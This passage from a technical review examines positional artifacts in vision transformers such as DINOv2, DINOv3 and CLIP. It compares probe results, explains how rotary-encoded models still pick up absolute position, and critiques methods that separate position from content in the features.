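Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* that position embeddings cannot fully explain the artifacts. They trained a copy of CLIP with added registers to match cleaner features, made by averaging over shifted and flipped versions of each image. Letting the position embeddings change during training improved the match, but the benefit shrank as they added more registers.

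This is weak evidence about the cause. Registers take part in attention, and patches at different positions can attend to them differently, so the network could learn to use registers to counteract a positional pattern even if the embedding that produced it did not change.

Yang and colleagues' method assumes that the artifacts form a pattern fixed to the grid. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption fits DINOv2 but not CLIP, where the artifacts neither stay in place nor move with the content when the image shifts. Artifact tokens had higher norms than their neighbours in DINOv2, but lower norms in the original CLIP and OpenCLIP.

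The low norms in OpenCLIP appear to contradict the abnormally high ones found by Darcet and colleagues and by Baxevanakis and colleagues. The difference may come from where the norms were measured. Chen and colleagues mostly work with the values from CLIP's last attention layer, and Darcet and colleagues noticed that in OpenCLIP the step that computes the values filters out the outliers.

For DINOv2, the two explanations are compatible and apply to different tokens. The embedding accounts for the ramps and the fixed texture, which affect patches across the whole grid, while the storage of global information accounts for the roughly 2% of patches with extreme norms. DINOv2-giant without registers shows both effects, since it has outliers and a probe can locate the remaining patches to within about one patch on average. CLIP's artifacts fit neither explanation well because they are not fixed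 to the grid and do not always have high norms.

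## Why do models with rotary encodings carry absolute position too?

DINOv3 has the highest ramp score of any network that Pawlowsky and colleagues measured, even though it uses rotary encoding, which ought to prevent positional artifacts. Rotary encoding adds no position vector at the input, and the attention score between two patches depends on position only through the offset between them.

These models probably carry absolute position because an offset from a fixed reference point gives the same information. The class token, the registers and the image border can all serve as reference points. Whether the signal is still present at the output seems to depend on the training, for reasons that are not yet clear.

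### DINOv3's position design

Siméoni and colleagues used rotary encoding in DINOv3 and added box jittering, a regularisation technique that randomly scales the patch coordinates, to avoid positional artifacts. Box jittering draws a new scaling factor *s* between 0.5 and 2 for every image and every layer. It is also meant to make the network robust to changes in resolution, scale and aspect ratio.

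Rotary encoding looked like a reasonable choice at the time. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had called it a promising way to reduce artifacts, although the one rotary network they examined, EVA-02, had a clear texture.

### Probe scores by model

The table gives all the results of the probe that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its features. The scores are *R*² on held-out patches.

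| Model | Encoding | Training | Micrographs | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (Small+) | Rotary | Self-supervised | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (Small) | Learned | Self-supervised | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MAE (Base) | Added at input | Self-supervised | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 (Base) | Learned | Self-supervised | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINO (Base) | Learned | Self-supervised | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
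| DINO (Small) | Learned | Self-supervised | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SAM | Learned | MAE, then segmentation | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DeiT (Base) | Learned | Category labels | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (Base) | Learned | Captions | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02 (Base) | Rotary | Predict CLIP's features | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| ViT (Base) | Learned | Category labels | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

DINOv3 scores highest on all three sets of images. On micrographs, its score of 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the image's width or height, less than half the error for DINOv2-S. The other rotary network, EVA-02, scores near the bottom.

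The scores show that rotary encoding is not enough to prevent ramps, but they do not show that it makes ramps stronger, because DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in its training data, patch size and losses too. Siméoni and colleagues also made the smaller DINOv3 networks by distillation, training them to reproduce the outputs of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the Small+ version would have learned to copy any ramps in the large model's features.

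### Position across the layers

Pawlowsky and colleagues also fitted a left-to-right ramp to each channel at every layer, averaging over 15 images. In DINOv2, many channels correlate with the ramp in the early layers and fewer do in later layers. The original DINO follows the same trend. In DINOv3, the correlations grow with depth. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both have a few channels that are almost pure ramps.

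Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute the difference to where position enters the model. DINOv2 adds its position embedding once, before the first block, while DINOv3 applies the rotation in every attention layer.

The fading in DINOv2 means that position becomes harder to read from any one channel. A linear probe that uses all channels together still recovers it about equally well at every layer.

Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about DINOv3 with a different method. They clustered the keys, queries, values and tokens of each layer and checked how strongly a patch's location determines its cluster. In DINO, location dominates the keys only in layers 2 and 3. In MAE, its effect on the keys becomes strong from about layer 5, and in DINOv3 it dominates them at every layer. Tokens usually depend on location much less than keys do, but in DINOv3 they come to depend on it strongly in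 the last layers. This surprised Yu and colleagues, who expected rotary encoding to weaken such effects.

The result for tokens matters more here than the result for keys, because tokens become the patch features that people use. Keys are used only inside attention, and a key read after the rotation contains position by design. However, part of the jump in the last layers could come from the final layer normalisation, which Yu and colleagues applied to the last layer's tokens. In their clustering test, this step changed DINOv3's segmentation score by about 15 points, far more than any other network's score.

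### Can a single rotary layer produce a ramp?

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested which encodings allow ramps by training a toy model with a single attention layer. The model learned to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each position from a fixed 32 by 32 array of random numbers. The layer had 32 channels and four attention heads, and they trained it for 5,000 epochs with each encoding.

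| Encoding | Learned the coordinates? |
|---|---|
| Learned embedding | Yes |
| Sinusoidal embedding | Yes |
| Rotary, one-dimensional | Yes |
| Rotary, two-dimensional | Yes |
| ALiBi | No |
| None | No |

The embeddings succeed trivially because they supply the coordinates directly. Rotary encoding also succeeds, and Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that its slowest-rotating channel pairs may represent long-range position. The layer fails without any encoding, which suggests that it did not simply memorise which random numbers belong to which place.

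However, the fixed input makes the toy model's task easier than a real network's. The most distinctive token is always in the same place, so a rotary layer could use it as a reference point and compute every other token's offset from it. Without an encoding, the layer could identify that token but not its distance. Real images have no such reference point because their content moves around. The toy model therefore shows that rotary encoding can convey absolute position when a reference point exists, but it doesn't show what DINOv3 uses as one.

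### How absolute position can enter

The attention formula shows which reference points are available. Within one head, the output for the patch at position *p* is

$$\mathbf{a}_p = \sum_j A_{pj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Rotary encoding changes the queries and keys but not the values **v**_j. Position can therefore reach a patch feature only through the attention weights *A*.

In a perfectly uniform image, every patch starts with the same token and so has the same value **v**. If patches could attend only to patches, **a**_p would equal **v** everywhere, because the weights sum to one. The feed-forward step maps identical tokens to identical tokens, so the patches would stay identical through every block. Rotary encoding therefore cannot create a positional pattern from a uniform image unless patches can also attend to tokens that aren't patches.

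#### Tokens without a rotation

DINOv3 does have something else. The DINOv3 code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, rotates the queries and keys of patch tokens only, and skips the class token and the registers. For one pair of channels, the score between a patch's rotated query and the class token's unrotated key is

$$(R(\omega p)\,\mathbf{q})\cdot\mathbf{k} = \|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{k}\|\cos(\omega p + \varphi)$$

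where φ is the angle from **k** to **q** before the rotation. The score depends on *p* itself and not on an offset between two patches. An unrotated key behaves like the key of a patch with coordinate 0, which in DINOv3 is the centre of the image.

The angle φ determines the shape of the pattern. If φ is 0, the score is proportional to cos(ω*p*), which is highest at the centre and falls towards the edges. If φ is −90 degrees, the score is proportional to sin(ω*p*), which rises steadily from one side to the other as long as ω*p* stays between −90 and 90 degrees. These are the two kinds of ramp that appear in real features.

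The attention step then writes this pattern into the patches. Let *w_p* be the weight that a patch gives to the class token, and **v**_c the class token's value. On the uniform image, with no registers, the output is

$$\mathbf{a}_p = (1-w_p)\,\mathbf{v} + w_p\,\mathbf{v}_c = \mathbf{v} + w_p\,(\mathbf{v}_c - \mathbf{v})$$

Every patch moves in the same direction in feature space, **v**_c − **v**, by an amount that depends on its position, which creates a positional artifact along that direction. Registers add four more tokens that can have the same effect.

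The effect can be substantial. Suppose ω*p* runs from −45 degrees at the left edge to 45 degrees at the right edge, φ is −90 degrees, and the scaled product of the two lengths is 1. The score then runs from −0.71 to 0.71. Because the softmax exponentiates the score, the class token's term is about four times as large at the right edge as at the left.

Box jittering does not remove this signal. It changes the angle from ω*p* to *s*ω*p*, which makes the ramp steeper or flatter but keeps the centre at 0 and left and right distinguishable. In the example, the angle at the right edge would vary between 22.5 and 90 degrees during training, and the score would still rise from left to right for every value of *s*.

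#### The image border

Borders can reveal position even when every score depends only on an offset. If *f* gives the score for each offset, the weights between patches are

$$A_{pj} = \frac{\exp f(j-p)}{Z_p}, \qquad Z_p = \sum_j \exp f(j-p)$$

The sum *Z_p* has the same number of terms for every patch, but the offsets differ between patches. A patch in the left column, for example, has no neighbours to its left, so *Z_p* depends on *p*.

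For example, suppose a head attends only to the surrounding patches and the class token, all equally. An interior patch has eight neighbours, so it gives the class token 1/9 of its attention (11%). An edge patch has five and gives it 1/6 (17%), and a corner patch has three and gives it 1/4 (25%). By the formula for **a**_p above, the features of border patches then differ from those of interior patches even if the image is blank. Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tune with a version of ALiBi whose distances wrap around the image. This avoids the problem because every patch has the same set of distances to the others.

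*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) measures a related effect in language models with rotary encoding. Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the softmax sums over fewer terms near the start of the text. Ruscio and colleagues tested how much adding absolute positions to offsets improves predictions of attention. The improvement was largest for the first five tokens and about a quarter as large for the next seven. When they let tokens attend in both directions, it fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size.

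The analogy with images is only partial, since image patches already attend in all directions. Mannes and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, using vision models with rotary encoding. Their probes located border patches much more accurately than interior ones, as expected if position information enters at the border first.

#### Growth with depth

Once position is in the residual stream, rotary encoding no longer keeps attention relative. The next block computes its queries and keys from tokens that already differ by position, so the score between two patches can depend on their absolute positions as well as their offset. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the rotation in language models, the advantage of absolute positions grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, which suggests that the queries and keys already contained position before the rotation.

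Every block can therefore use the position information from earlier blocks and add more from the unrotated tokens and the border. That would explain why positional channels become stronger with depth in DINOv3.

This account is derived from the attention formula and the published code, and it shows only that these routes exist. One could test it by preventing patches from attending to the class token and the registers. DINOv3's features for a uniform image should then show no positional pattern, though on ordinary images the border would still provide a signal.

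Strict dependence on offsets may not matter much for learning. *A Circular Argument* (2025) compares rotary encodings with Spherical RoPE, a variant without this property, and finds equivalent learning behaviour. The comparison does not test for ramps, but it gives little reason to expect training to push a network to keep its attention purely relative.

### Encoding or training objective?

EVA-02's images also have borders, but it scores only 0.09, so access to absolute position does not always produce ramps. In the table, the training objective separates the models much better than the encoding does. The six purely self-supervised networks score between 0.66 and 0.97 on micrographs, and the four that learned from labels, captions or CLIP's features score between 0.07 and 0.21. Both groups include networks with position embeddings and a network with rotary encoding.

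SAM complicates this division because it scores 0.77 despite its supervised training, which followed a self-supervised phase as an MAE. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the ramps could be left over from the first phase, or that the supervision itself could favour them, because segmentation needs an answer at every location while classification and captioning do not. SAM's score on micrographs is close to MAE's 0.79, which fits the first explanation. On white noise, however, SAM scores 0.91 and MAE only 0.70, so the second phase probably changed the ramps. Training SAM's architecture on segmentation from scratch would help to separate the two explanations.

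Clustering gives some support to the idea that masked image modelling is the training objective that leads models to encode absolute position. Yu and colleagues found that location strongly affects the keys of MAE, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which all learn to predict hidden patches. It has much less effect on the keys of DINO, which compares whole crops. This makes sense, because a network predicting a hidden patch benefits from attending to nearby patches, and keys that encode position make that easier.

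Two networks do not fit this explanation. DINO has strong ramps although it was trained without any loss on individual patches. Its positional signal may be too weak to determine the clusters but strong enough for a probe to find. EVA-02 was trained to predict hidden patches but has almost no ramps.

The prediction target may explain EVA-02's features. The model learned to reproduce CLIP's patch features, which contain almost no ramps, so a ramp in its output would not have helped it match them. Yang and colleagues noticed that EVA-02's visible artifacts resemble CLIP's, especially in the later layers, which also suggests that the target matters.

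In DINOv2 and DINOv3, by contrast, the target comes from a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. If the teacher's features contain a ramp, the student can predict that part of a hidden patch's features from the patch's location alone. Matching the ramp lowers the loss, and the averaging then passes it back into the teacher. This feedback could preserve or strengthen ramps, but that is a conjecture, and it cannot explain the ramps in DINO or MAE.

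The cause is still unknown, as Pawlowsky and colleagues acknowledge. The published networks they compared differ in data, size and training length as well as in objective. A cleaner test would be to train the same rotary network on the same images with different objectives, and run the probe at several points during training.

### Texture and ramps rank models differently

Yang and colleagues judged visible texture from colour pictures, and their ranking of the models differs sharply from that of the ramp probe.

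| Model | Visible texture | Ramp score on micrographs |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Very little | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 (Base) | Clear | 0.76 |
| DINO (Base) | Very little | 0.71 |
| CLIP | Clear | 0.12 |
| EVA-02 | Clear | 0.09 |

The two rankings differ because the methods detect different patterns. A ramp changes only slightly from one patch to the next, so it is easy to miss in a picture of a varied photograph, but a linear probe can add up weak traces of it from hundreds of channels. Blocky texture is easy to see in a picture, but a ramp probe detects little of it.

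Yang and colleagues' analysis of DINO and MAE supports this reading. They isolated the part of the features that stays fixed to the grid and found mostly low-frequency patterns in both networks, so both do have positional artifacts, but smooth ones. Chen and colleagues found that the texture in CLIP may not be fixed to the grid, in which case a probe for position could not be expected to detect it.

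Some of the disagreement could also come from the choice of networks. The CLIP model that Yang and colleagues used had extra training on ImageNet labels, and Pawlowsky and colleagues may have tested a different version. One group also used photographs, while the other used micrographs.

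## How do position and content mix from layer to layer?

In DINOv2, the early layers encode exactly where each patch lies, using many directions in feature space. The last layers encode only approximate horizontal and vertical coordinates, using about two directions. Attention scores depend mostly on content, often in combination with position.

Much of the evidence comes from a method that separates position from content by averaging over many images. The method counts anything that varies between images as content, including effects of position that vary.

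### Separating position from content by averaging

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, developed the method for language models. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, adapted it to images. Let **f**_{i,p} be the patch feature of image *i* at location *p* in some layer. The method writes it as a sum of three vectors:

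$$\mathbf{f}_{i,p} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{pos}_p + \mathbf{c}_{i,p}$$

The overall mean **μ** is the average feature over all images and locations. The positional component **pos**_p is the average feature at location *p* over all images, minus **μ**. The content residual **c**_{i,p} is what remains of the feature at location *p* in image *i* after subtracting **μ** and **pos**_p.

Suppose a layer has one channel, and the dataset has two images with two patches each. Image A has the value 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and image B has 3 on both sides. The overall mean is 3. The left patches average 4 and the right patches 2, so the positional component is +1 on the left and −1 on the right.

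| Patch | Feature | Overall mean | Positional component | Content residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 5 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| A, right | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B, left | 3 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| B, right | 3 | 3 | −1 | +1 |

The method assigns the same positional component to both images, although the two patches of image B do not differ. The residuals compensate by doubling the left-right difference in image A and cancelling it in image B.

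Song and Zhong split the residual further, into the image's own average (minus the overall mean) and a remainder. Both images here average 3, so the first part is zero and the whole residual is an interaction, meaning an effect of position that depends on the image. Doshi and colleagues call the whole residual "content".

With real images, the remainder also contains what each patch shows. The method cannot separate this local content from an interaction between position and content, because each image supplies only one feature per location. The left patch of image A could have the value 5 because it shows something unusual, or because position has a stronger effect in image A. Distinguishing the two would require showing the network the same content in a different place, as Yang and colleagues do for a denoising model that has a separate interaction term. Song and Zhong acknowledge that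 the remainder is not negligible and that they did not study it thoroughly.

The method can also count content as position. If most photographs have sky at the top, the average feature there partly represents sky. Song and Zhong addressed the equivalent problem in language by feeding random tokens to the model BLOOM. The positional component kept its smooth, low-dimensional shape, so the shape does not depend on the structure of real text. Doshi and colleagues computed their averages from ImageNet photographs. Running the same test with noise images would show how much of their positional component comes from the way people compose pictures.

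### Why a linear probe cannot test the separation

Doshi and colleagues checked their separation of position and content with linear probes that predict a patch's exact location, one of 256 for DINOv2. The probes were almost perfect on the original features in the early layers, but scored at chance on the content residuals in every layer. The paper presents this as confirmation that the residual contains no positional information that matters.

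The result was certain in advance, however. By definition, the residuals at any location average to zero over the images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{c}_{i,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{f}_{i,p} - \boldsymbol{\mu} - \mathbf{pos}_p = 0$$

Consider a probe with a weight vector **w**_k for each of *P* locations. If all weights are zero, it gives every location the same probability, 1/*P*. The gradient of its loss at that point is

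$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_k} = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{1}{NP}\sum_{i,p} \mathbf{c}_{i,p} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{c}_{i,k}\right) = 0$$

Both averages in the bracket are zero, so no small change to the weights reduces the loss. The loss of a linear probe has no false minima, so zero weights are optimal. A fully trained probe's predictions therefore don't depend on the residuals and are no better than chance. For the same reason, a linear regression on the pooled residuals of all images has an *R*² of 0 for any ramp.

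The argument holds exactly when the probe is trained on the same images used to compute the averages, and nearly exactly for other images of the same kind. Doshi and colleagues also trained and scored each probe on the same tokens. Chance accuracy therefore shows that they subtracted the averages correctly, but it cannot show that position information is gone.

Position can remain in the residual. In the example, the residuals of image A form a ramp from left to right, and those of image B form the reverse ramp. The two ramps cancel in a pooled regression, but a probe fitted within a single image, like the ramp probe of Pawlowsky and colleagues, could detect either one.

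The size of the residuals can also reveal location. Suppose they average to zero on both sides of the image, but are always +2 or −2 on the left and +1 or −1 on the right. A small non-linear network could then identify the side every time from their magnitude. Something similar could happen in real features if the centre of a photograph varies more than its edges. Training a non-linear probe on the residuals would test this.

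Doshi and colleagues describe the components as statistically orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of the positional component and the residual averages to zero. The variances of the two components therefore add. In the example, position and the residual each contribute 1 to the features' variance of 2. Position and content can still lie along the same direction, as they must in the example because it has only one channel.

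Position and content can occupy nearly separate directions in one network and overlap in another. Song and Zhong compared the positional vectors of several language models with the average vectors of whole texts. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.05, below the value of roughly 0.1 for random vectors. In Llama 2, it was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the texts.

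### What attention compares

The second stage of the method of Doshi and colleagues examines attention scores. Let *W* be the product of a head's query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix. Before scaling, the score between patches *p* and *r* is **f**_p *W* **f**_rᵀ. Singular value decomposition rewrites *W* as a sum of simple pieces, so that

$$\mathbf{f}_p W \mathbf{f}_r^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\mathbf{f}_p\cdot\mathbf{u}_k)(\mathbf{f}_r\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)$$

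Each piece, called a mode, consists of a query direction **u**_k, a key direction **v**_k and a strength σ_k. For example, if **u**_k responds to eyes and **v**_k to heads, the mode makes eye patches attend to head patches. An attention head in a Base network has 64 modes.

Each feature is the sum of the overall mean, the positional component and the content residual, so every mode splits into nine products. Suppose a mode has σ = 2. The query patch's position contributes 1 along **u** and its content 0.5, while the key patch's position contributes 0 along **v** and its content 3. The mode adds 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 to the score from the query's position and the key's content, and 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 from the content of both. It therefore mostly makes patches at certain positions attend to a certain kind of content.

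Doshi and colleagues square these products to get energies and combine pairs such as position–content and content–position, which leaves six types of interaction. They apply the method to all 12 layers of two networks, a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and a DINOv2-B/14 with registers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

Content–content and content–position interactions together account for most of the energy in both networks, especially in the deeper layers. DINOv2 has more content–position energy than the supervised network at every layer. It also spreads its energy over many modes, while the supervised network concentrates it in a few strong ones.

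In visualizations of individual DINOv2 modes, some content–content modes link parts of an animal, such as the ear and the snout. Position–position modes form left-to-right sweeps, top-to-bottom gradients, or wave patterns, regardless of the image. Content–position modes respond to particular object parts depending on where those parts are.

Song and Zhong found a comparable division in GPT-2. The position–position term determines the attention pattern in a head that attends to neighbouring words, while the content–content term determines it in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same word or to the word that followed that copy.

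Energy is only an approximate measure of influence because it is computed from the scores before the softmax. A term with the overall mean on the key side adds the same amount to every patch's score, which the softmax cancels. Such a term has no effect on how attention divides among patches, however large its energy, while terms with position or content on the key side do. Energy is therefore less reliable for comparisons that involve the overall mean than for comparing position with content.

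#### Do heads specialise?

Doshi and colleagues also placed each mode in a triangle whose corners stand for the overall mean, position and content. In both networks, most modes lie near a corner or along an edge, and few lie in the middle. They conclude that modes and whole heads specialise in one kind of interaction, slightly more so in DINOv2.

This conclusion is less certain because they rescale the energies of the 64 modes to sum to 1 for each head and each type of interaction. Position–position interactions then count as much as content–content interactions, even if they are far weaker. A mode near the position corner has a larger share of its head's positional interactions than of its content interactions, but content may still account for most of the mode's energy before rescaling. The totals for each layer cannot use this rescaling because it would make every type of interaction equal.

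The comparison between training methods also covers only two networks, which differ in training data, patch size and registers as well as in their objective. Any of these differences could explain the higher content–position energy.

### From many directions to two

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, tracked position information through the layers of DINOv2-B with registers. They recovered a vector for each of the 256 locations by averaging the features there across a million ImageNet photographs, and also by taking the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict the location. The two methods gave consistent results.

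They then measured the rank of this set of vectors, which is the number of directions the set effectively uses. In the early layers the rank is high, and a linear classifier finds the exact location almost perfectly. The classifier remains accurate up to about layer 8 and then gets much worse. The rank falls steadily to about 2 in the last layers, where the vectors lie on a smooth sheet. The class token and the registers remain easy to identify throughout.

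Doshi and colleagues ran PCA on the positional component and plotted the first three principal components. In DINOv2, the 256 locations form a sheet at every layer, and neighbouring patches stay next to each other. In the supervised network, the sheet has collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

Fel and colleagues found many directions in the early layers of DINOv2, while Doshi and colleagues saw a sheet at every layer. These findings are compatible because Doshi and colleagues plotted only three components, which cannot show more than three dimensions. The early layers can contain both the sheet and many weaker directions that identify individual patches. By the last layers, most of these weaker directions are gone and the sheet remains.

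If the positional component were exactly a line, it could represent only one linear combination of row and column, so a linear probe could explain at most half of the variance in the two coordinates on average. The supervised ViT that Pawlowsky and colleagues tested scored only 0.07 on micrographs, so most of its positional signal must have been weak as well as low-dimensional.

Smoothness helps explain why the positional component needs so few directions. Song and Zhong proved that if the similarity between positional vectors changes smoothly with location, a few slow waves can approximate it well, and the error shrinks quickly as one adds waves. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves accounted for 99.7% of the pattern. The slowest wave is a ramp that falls steadily from one end of the sequence to the other. The proof covers one-dimensional sequences, but a similar argument should hold along the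 rows and columns of an image.

#### Does the training objective decide how fast position fades?

Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference between the sheet and the line to self-supervised training. Results from Mannes and colleagues suggest that training with labels does not always erase position. They shuffled the patches, as in their border experiment, then measured how often a linear probe finds a patch's exact location among 196, where chance is 0.5%. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for four Base networks with learned position embeddings.

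| Network | After 2 blocks | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, large dataset | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Labels, strong augmentation | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| Labels, sharpness-aware optimiser | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |

The optimiser in the third row, which Mannes and colleagues abbreviate as SAM, favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. It is unrelated to the segmentation model of the same name. The three networks trained on labels end with accuracies between 8% and 91%, and DINO falls within that range, so the details of training matter at least as much as the presence of labels. None of these networks saw shuffled images in training, so the numbers may differ for ordinary photographs.

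#### Does position make the layers look alike?

Doshi and colleagues also compared the layers within each network. For each image, they concatenated all of a layer's token vectors and correlated the result with the corresponding vector from every other layer. In DINOv2, the complete features were similar across layers, but the content residuals changed much more between early and late layers. In the supervised network, the results for complete features and content residuals were nearly the same.

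They conclude that a persistent positional signal makes the layers of DINOv2 look more alike than they are, while the content keeps changing. But the residual lacks the overall mean as well as the positional component. The correlation they used subtracts a single number from the whole vector, not a separate mean for each channel, so an overall mean that persisted from layer to layer would also raise the similarity. Repeating the comparison after subtracting only the overall mean would show how much of the difference is due to position.

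The paper argues that a stable positional sheet and changing content together explain why DINOv2 recognises whole shapes better than supervised networks do. This is a hypothesis, since the study does not test whether altering either property makes shape recognition worse.

### Why coordinates outlast exact location

Doshi and colleagues report that the accuracy of probes for exact location in DINOv2 falls to about 20% in the deepest layers. Yet Pawlowsky and colleagues found that a linear probe using all of DINOv2's channels recovers coordinates about equally well at every layer. We would expect both results if the positional component shrinks to a two-dimensional sheet.

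A flat sheet can hold 256 separate points in a 16 by 16 grid, but neighbouring points are close together. If every location had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, any two locations would be equally far apart. That distance would be about nine times the distance between neighbours on the sheet, for vectors of the same average size. Differences in content shift each feature a little, which on the sheet is enough to make it look as if it came from a neighbouring location.

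Coordinates are much less sensitive to such shifts, because mistaking a patch for its neighbour changes the coordinates very little. To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a probe reads the row and column of each patch on a 16 by 16 grid with independent, normally distributed errors, and a classifier chooses the nearest patch.

| Typical error per coordinate | Exact patch correct | *R*² on coordinates |
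|---|---|---|
| 0.2 patches | 98% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 patches | 49% | 0.99 |
| 1 patch | 18% | 0.95 |
| 2 patches | 6% | 0.81 |

When the error grows from 0.2 patches to 1, the classifier's accuracy falls from almost 100% to 20%, while *R*² hardly changes. A layer with 20% accuracy can therefore still encode coordinates to within about one patch. Which measure matters depends on how the features are used. For example, a ramp strong enough to disturb a clustering algorithm can be present in a layer where exact-location probes mostly fail.

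The supervised network that Doshi and colleagues studied also ends at about 20%. It would be hard to identify so many patches from a single line, so weaker directions that the PCA plot doesn't show probably still contain some position information.

Mannes and colleagues found a case where features keep each patch's exact location but lose the layout of the grid. They shuffled a network's position embeddings so that each location received the vector of some other location. A probe still identified the exact location almost every time after two blocks, because every location had its own fixed vector. But nearby patches no longer had similar features. The rank correlation between feature similarity and patch proximity fell from between 0.47 and 0.76 to about 0.

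### Smooth feature maps without position

A PCA picture of DINOv2 features usually changes smoothly across an object. This smoothness could come from position, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the directions their location classifier uses from each feature and running PCA again. The pictures were still smooth and still followed object outlines.

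They also found that position does not usually dominate PCA visualizations of photographs. On average, the positional directions matched an image's third to fifth principal components, not the first two.

Content can easily explain the remaining smoothness, because neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object and attention mixes information between them. The test removes only the positional information that a linear classifier can use, so some may remain. It does show that smoothness in a picture is not by itself a sign of a positional artifact.

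Fel and colleagues suggest that a patch feature is a sum of several blends, such as one that places the patch between left and right and another between kinds of animal. Attention could produce such sums because it adds up weighted averages from its heads. If the positional blend did not depend on the others, averaging features over images would recover it well. Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as compatible with this idea, but not as proof.

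### Positional concepts in sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for position without starting from averages. Fel and colleagues trained one on DINOv2-B with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, or concepts, allowing about eight per token. Nearly all concepts were active only for particular kinds of content, but three were active across the entire dataset, and these three indicate whether a patch lies towards the left, right or bottom of the image.

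These three concepts are weaker than most others when active, but they are always available, as one would expect when a dictionary represents a two-dimensional sheet. Dictionary coefficients cannot be negative, so a left–right axis requires either two opposite concepts or one whose strength changes steadily across the image.

Mannes and colleagues found a much more detailed positional code early in the network. They trained dictionaries of 3,840 concepts on the features after two blocks, using the four networks in the accuracy table that have position embeddings. In each network, 18 to 24 concepts responded to rows or columns. In the network trained on a large labelled dataset, 18 of the 20 positional concepts each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the grid in order. The bands stayed in place when the researchers changed the photograph or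 shuffled its patches.

The roughly 20 bands near the input and three broad directions at the output are consistent with a position code that changes from exact locations to approximate coordinates. But the two studies examined different networks, and nobody has yet followed the concepts of a single network through all its layers.

#### Does the network use these concepts?

Mannes and colleagues tested the concepts by setting them to zero inside the network. Without the row concepts, the row became much harder to read while the column remained almost intact, and the reverse held for the column concepts. With all 20 concepts at zero, exact-location accuracy in the network trained on a large labelled dataset fell from nearly 100% to 23% and did not recover in any later layer.

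They then moved the concepts between patches and measured ImageNet accuracy. Replacing a patch's positional concepts with those from the same location in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between patches of the same image, which gave each patch the wrong location, lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. The pixels were unchanged, so the networks must have relied on the locations that these concepts encode. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because a probe shows only that information is present.

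Adding back the part of the features that the dictionary fails to reconstruct raised exact-location accuracy again, to between 57% and 93% depending on the network, but the similarity between neighbouring patches stayed low. The band concepts therefore account for most of the grid-like structure, but the network also stores location in directions that the dictionary misses.

#### Rotary models

The same search found no band concepts in two networks with rotary encoding, DINOv3 and one trained on labels. Mannes and colleagues measured how selective a concept is by dividing its average activation in its strongest row or column by its average over the whole image. Positional concepts averaged between 5.2 and 9.8 in the networks with position embeddings. The highest values in the rotary networks were 1.8 in DINOv3 and 3.4 in the label-trained network.

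However, this measure favours bands. A concept that rises evenly from zero on one side of the image to its maximum on the other scores only 2. DINOv3 has the strongest ramps that Pawlowsky and colleagues measured, so its positional concepts could be ramps rather than bands. The dictionaries also distort rotary networks more, so Mannes and colleagues edited the rotations directly instead.

When all rotations were switched off in the first six blocks of four rotary networks and left on in the last six, the networks rebuilt between 50% and 71% of the lost grid-like structure by the last block. Most of the heads that contributed strongly rebuilt mainly the rows or mainly the columns. A network with a position embedding cannot recover this way, because it receives position information only once.

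Mannes and colleagues also stopped patches from attending to the class token and the registers. After four blocks, probes still identified the row or column of border patches with 72–91% accuracy, so the border alone gives rotary networks a reference point for absolute position. In DINOv3, though, the registers accounted for about four-fifths of the grid-like structure at that depth.

Another network was trained with both a position embedding and rotations. With the rotations switched off, exact location became slightly easier to read (88.6%, up from 85.1%), but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. Switching off the rotations disrupts attention in every layer, so not all of the drop in accuracy is due to missing position. Still, a network can contain a very readable code for location that does not replace the one its attention layers learned to use.

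## How do the patterns harm segmentation and matching?

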